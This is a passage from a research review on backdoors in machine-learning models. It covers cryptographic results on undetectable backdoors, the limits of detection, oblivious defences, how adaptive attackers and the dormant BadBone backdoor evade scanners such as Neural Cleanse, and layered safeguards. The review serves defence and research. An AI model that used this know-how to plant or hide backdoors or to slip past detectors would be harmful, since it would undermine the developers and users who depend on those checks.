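The best-known negative results come from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than guessing when it tries to tell the backdoored model from one produced by a specified honest training procedure. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Their theorems differ in what the checker may see and which models they cover.

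| What the checker may use | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Models from any training procedure | Inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Weights, architecture, training data and the random numbers used in training | Random Fourier feature networks, with one hidden layer of cosine neurons and random first-layer weights | Worst-case problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices |
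| The same | ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Finding a fully connected group hidden in a large random graph (planted clique) |

The first theorem covers a very wide range of models but severely restricts the checker, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide its backdoor from someone who reads the weights. The other two theorems assume a checker who can see everything, but they cover only simple networks. Their attacker uses the agreed training data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. These limits qualify the paper's broad conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

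The later *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the full-access theorems require weights drawn from a known random distribution, and a pretrained network has no such distribution to compare it with. The paper also describes an extension to arbitrary networks that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims undetectable backdoors for training algorithms that meet three constraints.

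None of these theorems makes an ordinary BadNets patch undetectable. The patch attacker poisons the data and trains as usual, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral filters can find its traces. Detection also doesn't always require access to the weights, since DeBackdoor found most of the patch backdoors in its tests using only a model's output probabilities. The theorems do rule out a scanner that could certify any model from any source.

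Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a general reason why poisoning can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on labelled examples installs the rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor, then training is also a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain her own copy. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it.

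Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. In one, the key was a single position in the input, and the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. In the other, the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, and both stayed at chance.

The argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. For a visible patch, a few captured photographs might be enough, but a buyer inspecting a model before release has none. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't guarantee that the buyer can detect the backdoor or find a first trigger.

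### Defence as a game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies a defender who has to judge a single input while the model is running. The attacker starts with a function from some class, such as all small decision trees, and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. He replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. A class is defendable if she can do this with high probability.

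The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could pick one for which the altered function looks entirely normal. Since the attacker's strategy has to work for most triggers, the defender can use the function's behavior on other inputs to detect the backdoor.

With unlimited computing time, defence is exactly as hard as learning. The defender can label many random inputs with the suspect function, and nearly all these labels will be right because the backdoor alters the function on so few inputs. She then checks what other functions that fit the labels predict for the input in question, and flags the input if they mostly disagree with the suspect function. This works for classes of functions in which a moderate number of examples determines most of the remaining answers, which are the classes that can be learned from examples.

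When defenders have limited time, every class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and some classes, such as small decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. But no efficient defence exists for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, because an attacker can then write a function whose code doesn't reveal where it was altered. Under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all programs of moderate size is rich enough.

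This game is a poor model of a fixed-patch attack. The attacker chooses the patch, and a stop sign with a sticker isn't a random draw from ordinary images, so the positive results don't guarantee a defence. The negative result assumes an attacker who can write any function, whereas a poisoner has to accept whatever training produces. The unlimited defender's strategy suggests a practical test, in which a buyer trains a second network on clean images labelled by the suspect model and compares the two networks' outputs on incoming images. The second network would not have been trained on the sticker, so it would probably still classify the sign as a stop sign, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

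### Why every detector needs assumptions

The cryptographic results depend on limits to computing power. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use statistics instead. They treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, clean and backdoored. They prove that a universal detector, one that uses no information about how the attacker behaves, cannot exist unless the alphabet (the set of possible input values) is very small. A greyscale digit image has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so the exception doesn't apply to images.

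Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. The theorem doesn't apply to a scanner that looks for a patch covering less than a tenth of the image, because its design relies on the assumption that the attacker uses a small patch.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without information about how the training data should look, no algorithm can tell a planted feature from a natural one. Suppose 5% of the images labelled "speed limit" contain a small yellow square. An attacker may have pasted it there, or one manufacturer may print a yellow logo on its signs. The images, the labels and the trained network could be identical in both cases.

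Existing filters avoid this problem by relying on assumptions, which are often unstated. Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they develop a way to detect the poisoned examples under a formal version of this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary patch, but less so when the backdoor works only some of the time or the dataset has strong natural shortcuts.

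The argument limits only what a defender can learn from the data alone. In the example, she can still phone the sign manufacturer or check where the images came from. The distinction also matters less to a buyer who would reject the model either way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may still be able to use a model safely when she can't tell whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that she can sometimes provably remove or weaken a backdoor using only queries to the model. The approach relies on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. It draws on random self-reducibility, which means she can work out the answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones.

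Linear functions give a simple example. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, calculated with whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks r at random and queries the suspect model on x + r and r instead of x. Each query on its own is completely random, so it doesn't depend on whether x contains a trigger. If the model is wrong on 0.1% of all inputs, including every triggered one, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 0.2%, so the defender almost always gets the right answer for a triggered input without knowing that it was triggered.

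Nobody has a comparable formula for photographs. The label of a stop sign can't be worked out from a model's answers on random images, so the method doesn't currently apply to a road-sign recogniser. The 2022 paper offers another method that requires only some smoothness in the correct answers. The defender averages the model's outputs over several copies of the input, each with random noise added, which protects against changes much smaller than the noise. A bright sticker is a large change, and noise strong enough to mask it would also hide much of the sign.

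The same paper considers a check on training in which the trainer could, in principle, prove cryptographically that he ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, using random numbers that the buyer provided or could verify. In the outsourced setting of Gu and colleagues, this would rule out the patch attack, because the trainer could not add poisoned images to the buyer's dataset. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the check is much harder to apply when the buyer also relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method. It also wouldn't protect a developer who gathers images from outside, since honest training on poisoned data installs the backdoor just as well.

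## Whether a patch backdoor can pass verification

No one has yet proved that a network of ordinary size is free of backdoors triggered by a visible patch, so a buyer has to rely on checks that can fail. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, mainly over whether every working patch backdoor must disturb the activations and whether anyone can find the disturbance before release.

### Two views of the trace

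On one view, a fixed patch is detectable because training turns it into a feature that all the poisoned images share, and a feature strong enough to outweigh a stop sign should be noticeable. Cheng and colleagues come close to this position. They accept that newer attacks shrink the difference between triggered and clean inputs across a whole layer, but argue that the difference still shows in single neurons. Even a backdoor that depends on ordinary features, they write, "still necessitates reasonably large activation values". Xu and colleagues say that early attacks with small, fixed triggers "can be easily detected by backdoor defenses" such as activation clustering and Neural Cleanse.

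The other view is that ordinary training produces the trace as a by-product, and that most attackers in published tests never tried to hide it. Training rewards the right label, not a large activation, so other weights may produce the same labels with less disturbance. Xu and colleagues also support part of this view, complaining that recent detectors "overly rely on highly distinguishable prominent backdoor features". Reese and colleagues found that very large networks trained for simple tasks offer "a lot more opportunity for back-doors to be embedded stealthily".

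One of Xu and colleagues' experiments gives some support to both views. They varied the share of poisoned images behind a BadNets patch and measured how badly the suspected backdoor features, taken alone, misled the network's last layer. The loss from these features fell from 2.06 at 10% poison to 0.17 at 1%, where the patch still worked on 98.7% of images. The trace can therefore weaken greatly while the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changes. Even at 1% poison, retraining with their method, BAN, cut the ASR to 2.7%. The loss is only a rough measure of the trace, since it depends on how the method divides the features.

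A team at Indiana University, whose analysis appears in the TrojAI report, worked out which of the attacker's choices matter. They compare the ordinary task with the task a backdoored model has in effect learned, and argue that the distance between the two determines how detectable the backdoor is. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works, and let β be the weight that training gave to triggered inputs relative to those ordinary ones. If the patch never occurs naturally, their bounds put the distance at

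βq / (1 + βq)

With β = 0.1, a trigger that works on every input gives a distance of 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. A trigger limited to one of ten equally common classes gives 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.01, which fits the poor results of many detectors on source-specific backdoors. A trigger that tolerates small distortions works on more inputs, which increases the distance. A sticker on a real stop sign needs that tolerance, so a physical attack should be easier to detect than one that delivers an exact digital patch. However, the distance describes what the model has learned, and a scanner without the trigger may detect only part of that.

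The first view's conclusion about release also holds only if a buyer can expose the trace without the attacker's patch.

### Four meanings of passing

People who say that a backdoor passes verification may have any of four checks in mind.

| Check | What a patch backdoor leaves to find | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test on clean images | Usually nothing, sometimes a small loss of accuracy | Yes. Two of the three backdoored road-sign detectors in the BadNets study were within one point of the clean one. |
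| Audit of the training data | The same patch in many images, often with wrong labels, and a separate group of activations | Often not, if the patch is simple and the auditor has the data actually used. Rare or source-specific poison passed some filters but not others. |
| Scan of the finished model | A small patch that changes most labels, or unusual neurons, weights or scores | Sometimes. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, Neural Cleanse found 90% of patches that worked on any class but 7% of those limited to one class. |
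| Repeated checks of the deployed copy | A changed file, if someone altered it after approval, and the trigger itself once an attacker uses it | Yes, while the trigger is unused, if the approved file already contained a backdoor that the scan missed. After that, it depends on the input monitor. |

Much of the dispute comes from applying evidence from one of these rows to another. The BadNets experiments show that a patch backdoor passes an accuracy test, but they don't show that it passes a scan. Good results from a filter on training data support the confident view for a developer who trains in-house, but not for a buyer of a finished model, who has less to inspect and may face an attacker who controlled all of the training. Even the developer can't rely on latent separability if the attacker designed the data to suppress it.

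### When the attacker knows the check

An adaptive attacker knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to evade it. For any published detector, an error rate measured on attacks that weren't designed this way doesn't predict its performance against adaptive attacks.

Defenders' own evaluations give mixed results. Cheng and colleagues tested repair methods on CIFAR-10 against an attack meant to make triggered inputs resemble clean ones. The attack still worked on 15% of triggered images after repair with their own method, UNIT, and on 18% to 70% after repair with seven other methods. The researchers concede that UNIT falls short against two newer attacks that keep the correct labels on poisoned images. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the two feature-blurring attacks that BAN withstood, and it flagged 18 of 20 models backdoored with one attack but none of the 20 backdoored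 with the other.

In the tests described earlier, ABS and SCAn withstood their developers' attempts to evade them, while FeatureRE, MM-BD, Ex-Ray and Beatrix became much less reliable. At moderate settings, the attacks on those four lowered clean accuracy by about two to seven points. A buyer might notice a loss of seven points but could easily attribute a loss of two to chance or a different training run. The success of ABS and SCAn is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers have little reason to keep attacking a detector they want to publish.

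The TrojAI programme offers limited evidence on this point despite its size. Reese and colleagues say that many early rounds concentrated on simple attacks and that their work on more advanced ones was limited. In follow-up tests on language models from a question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the detectors' AUC by less than 0.05 in the median case. In a later round, four detectors had ranked the original language models perfectly, but on a small set of models with weaker backdoors the worst of them did little better than guessing. In the trigger-phrase experiment described earlier, detection from the activations had an average AUC of 0.998 or 0.865, depending on one choice the evaluators made when planting the trojans. These results show that the person who plants a backdoor can change how easy it is to detect, though they don't measure how well patches would evade an image scanner.

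This objection tends to leave out the defender's ability to keep a released model file and scan it again with new tools. The file can't adapt to those tools, so the attacker has to evade methods he has never seen while also keeping clean accuracy high and making the trigger work. The defender loses this advantage if the supplier hosts the model and can replace it at will, and a later detection doesn't undo any harm the backdoor has already caused.

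### When the model checked is not the model used

Even an accurate scan can miss a backdoor if the model changes afterwards. Many users download a backbone, a large pre-trained model, and adapt it to their own task. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (June 2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor that activates only when the user has adapted the backbone in a particular way and the input contains the trigger.

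Before adaptation, the trigger in one test worked on 0.10% of images, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both look for a patch that changes the labels, rated all six poisoned models as clean. They were run before adaptation, when the attacker's trigger did almost nothing, so their ratings may have been correct at that stage but wrong for the adapted model the user would eventually run.

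MNTD, a detector that learns from reference models to recognise backdoored ones, still detected dormant backdoors in the larger models with high probability, but it missed most of the smaller models. This suggests that a dormant backdoor can leave a trace that a search for a working patch doesn't find. The two repair methods for which the article gives an outcome did badly. CLP suppressed the backdoor but degraded the model too much for it to be reliable, and D-BR left the backdoor in place.

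BadBone also has narrow requirements. The user has to adapt the model by prompt learning, which typically learns a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user also has to match old labels to new ones the way the provider recommends. The provider needs a fair idea of the eventual task, because a poor guess can leave the adapted model almost useless and alert the user. Help Net Security calls the work a laboratory demonstration and says researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

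Other changes can open the same gap. Reese and colleagues describe large image collections whose files sit on many web domains, some of which expire and go up for sale. Someone who bought one of these domains could replace its images after an audit, and developers who downloaded them again would train on unchecked data. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the shared cloud AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private material. Reese and colleagues warn that such weaknesses could let an intruder modify models. An employee with legitimate access could also modify them.

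### Replies to the timing objection

The most direct defence is to scan the final adapted model, including any learned prompt and the final matching of labels. For BadBone, this would meet the first of the two conditions, and a trigger search could then try to meet the second. The reported scans took place before adaptation, so they don't show how well this would work. According to Help Net Security, the researchers also propose other tests, such as checking whether the model behaves consistently under different prompts, and testing the prompt and the trigger separately. The final scan has the usual error rates, and it has to be repeated whenever someone adapts the model again. A company that adapts one backbone for 50 customers has 50 models to scan. If each scan had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would get two or three false alarms on average even if every model were clean.

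A provenance record lists where a model came from, who trained it, which data they used and every change since then. If a backbone later turns out to be poisoned, the company can find all 50 models built on it. A scanner's operator can also use the record to identify which version to test. But the record can't show that the original supplier was honest or that the training images were clean.

Signing a model file can reveal changes made after approval. The person who approves the model computes a cryptographic hash of the file and signs it with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the deployed file is the approved one. This would catch a replaced or edited file, provided that the attacker doesn't control the signing key. It wouldn't catch BadBone, because prompt learning can leave the downloaded file unchanged. The signature also has to cover the prompt, the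 label matching and the software that combines them with the model, and even then it would only show that the user is running the approved system, including any backdoor it contained when it was approved. Checking the stored file also misses changes to the copy in memory, such as those made by the bit-flipping attacks that Abbasi and colleagues describe.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Reese and colleagues discuss as a protection against insiders, regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones. For a model served this way, a refresh should undo tampering with the running copy, but it would also restore any backdoor already in the approved file.

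Input monitoring depends least on when the scan took place, because the monitor runs on the adapted model in use and, if an attack comes, receives the real trigger. The operator has to set the alarm threshold using clean inputs to the adapted model, since a threshold set on the backbone may no longer fit. The monitor can still miss a triggered input, and the system needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A face-recognition lock can stay shut and call a guard, but a moving car has to act even when its reading of a stop sign may be wrong.

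### What TrojAI recommends

Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not yet appeared in attacks outside the laboratory, and that experiments with TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is some evidence that patch backdoors are rare, but the detectors would also have found little if backdoors were common but of kinds they tend to miss.

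The report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated "AI Red Team", which tests systems by attacking them, or a certification body to test models before they go into critical systems. It also recommends a risk analysis for each use and continued investment in AI security research. It says that "No single safeguard is sufficient" and advises combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance, input filtering, ordinary cybersecurity around the deployed model and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour.

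Like pairs of detectors, these checks work best together when they fail for different reasons. A signature can detect a file swapped after the scan, and an input monitor may catch a trigger that the scanner couldn't reconstruct. A certificate from such a body should name the exact file, any adaptation, the date and the kinds of trigger the testers searched for. Readers could then tell when a change to the model had ended the certificate's coverage, and which models needed another scan after a new kind of attack appeared.
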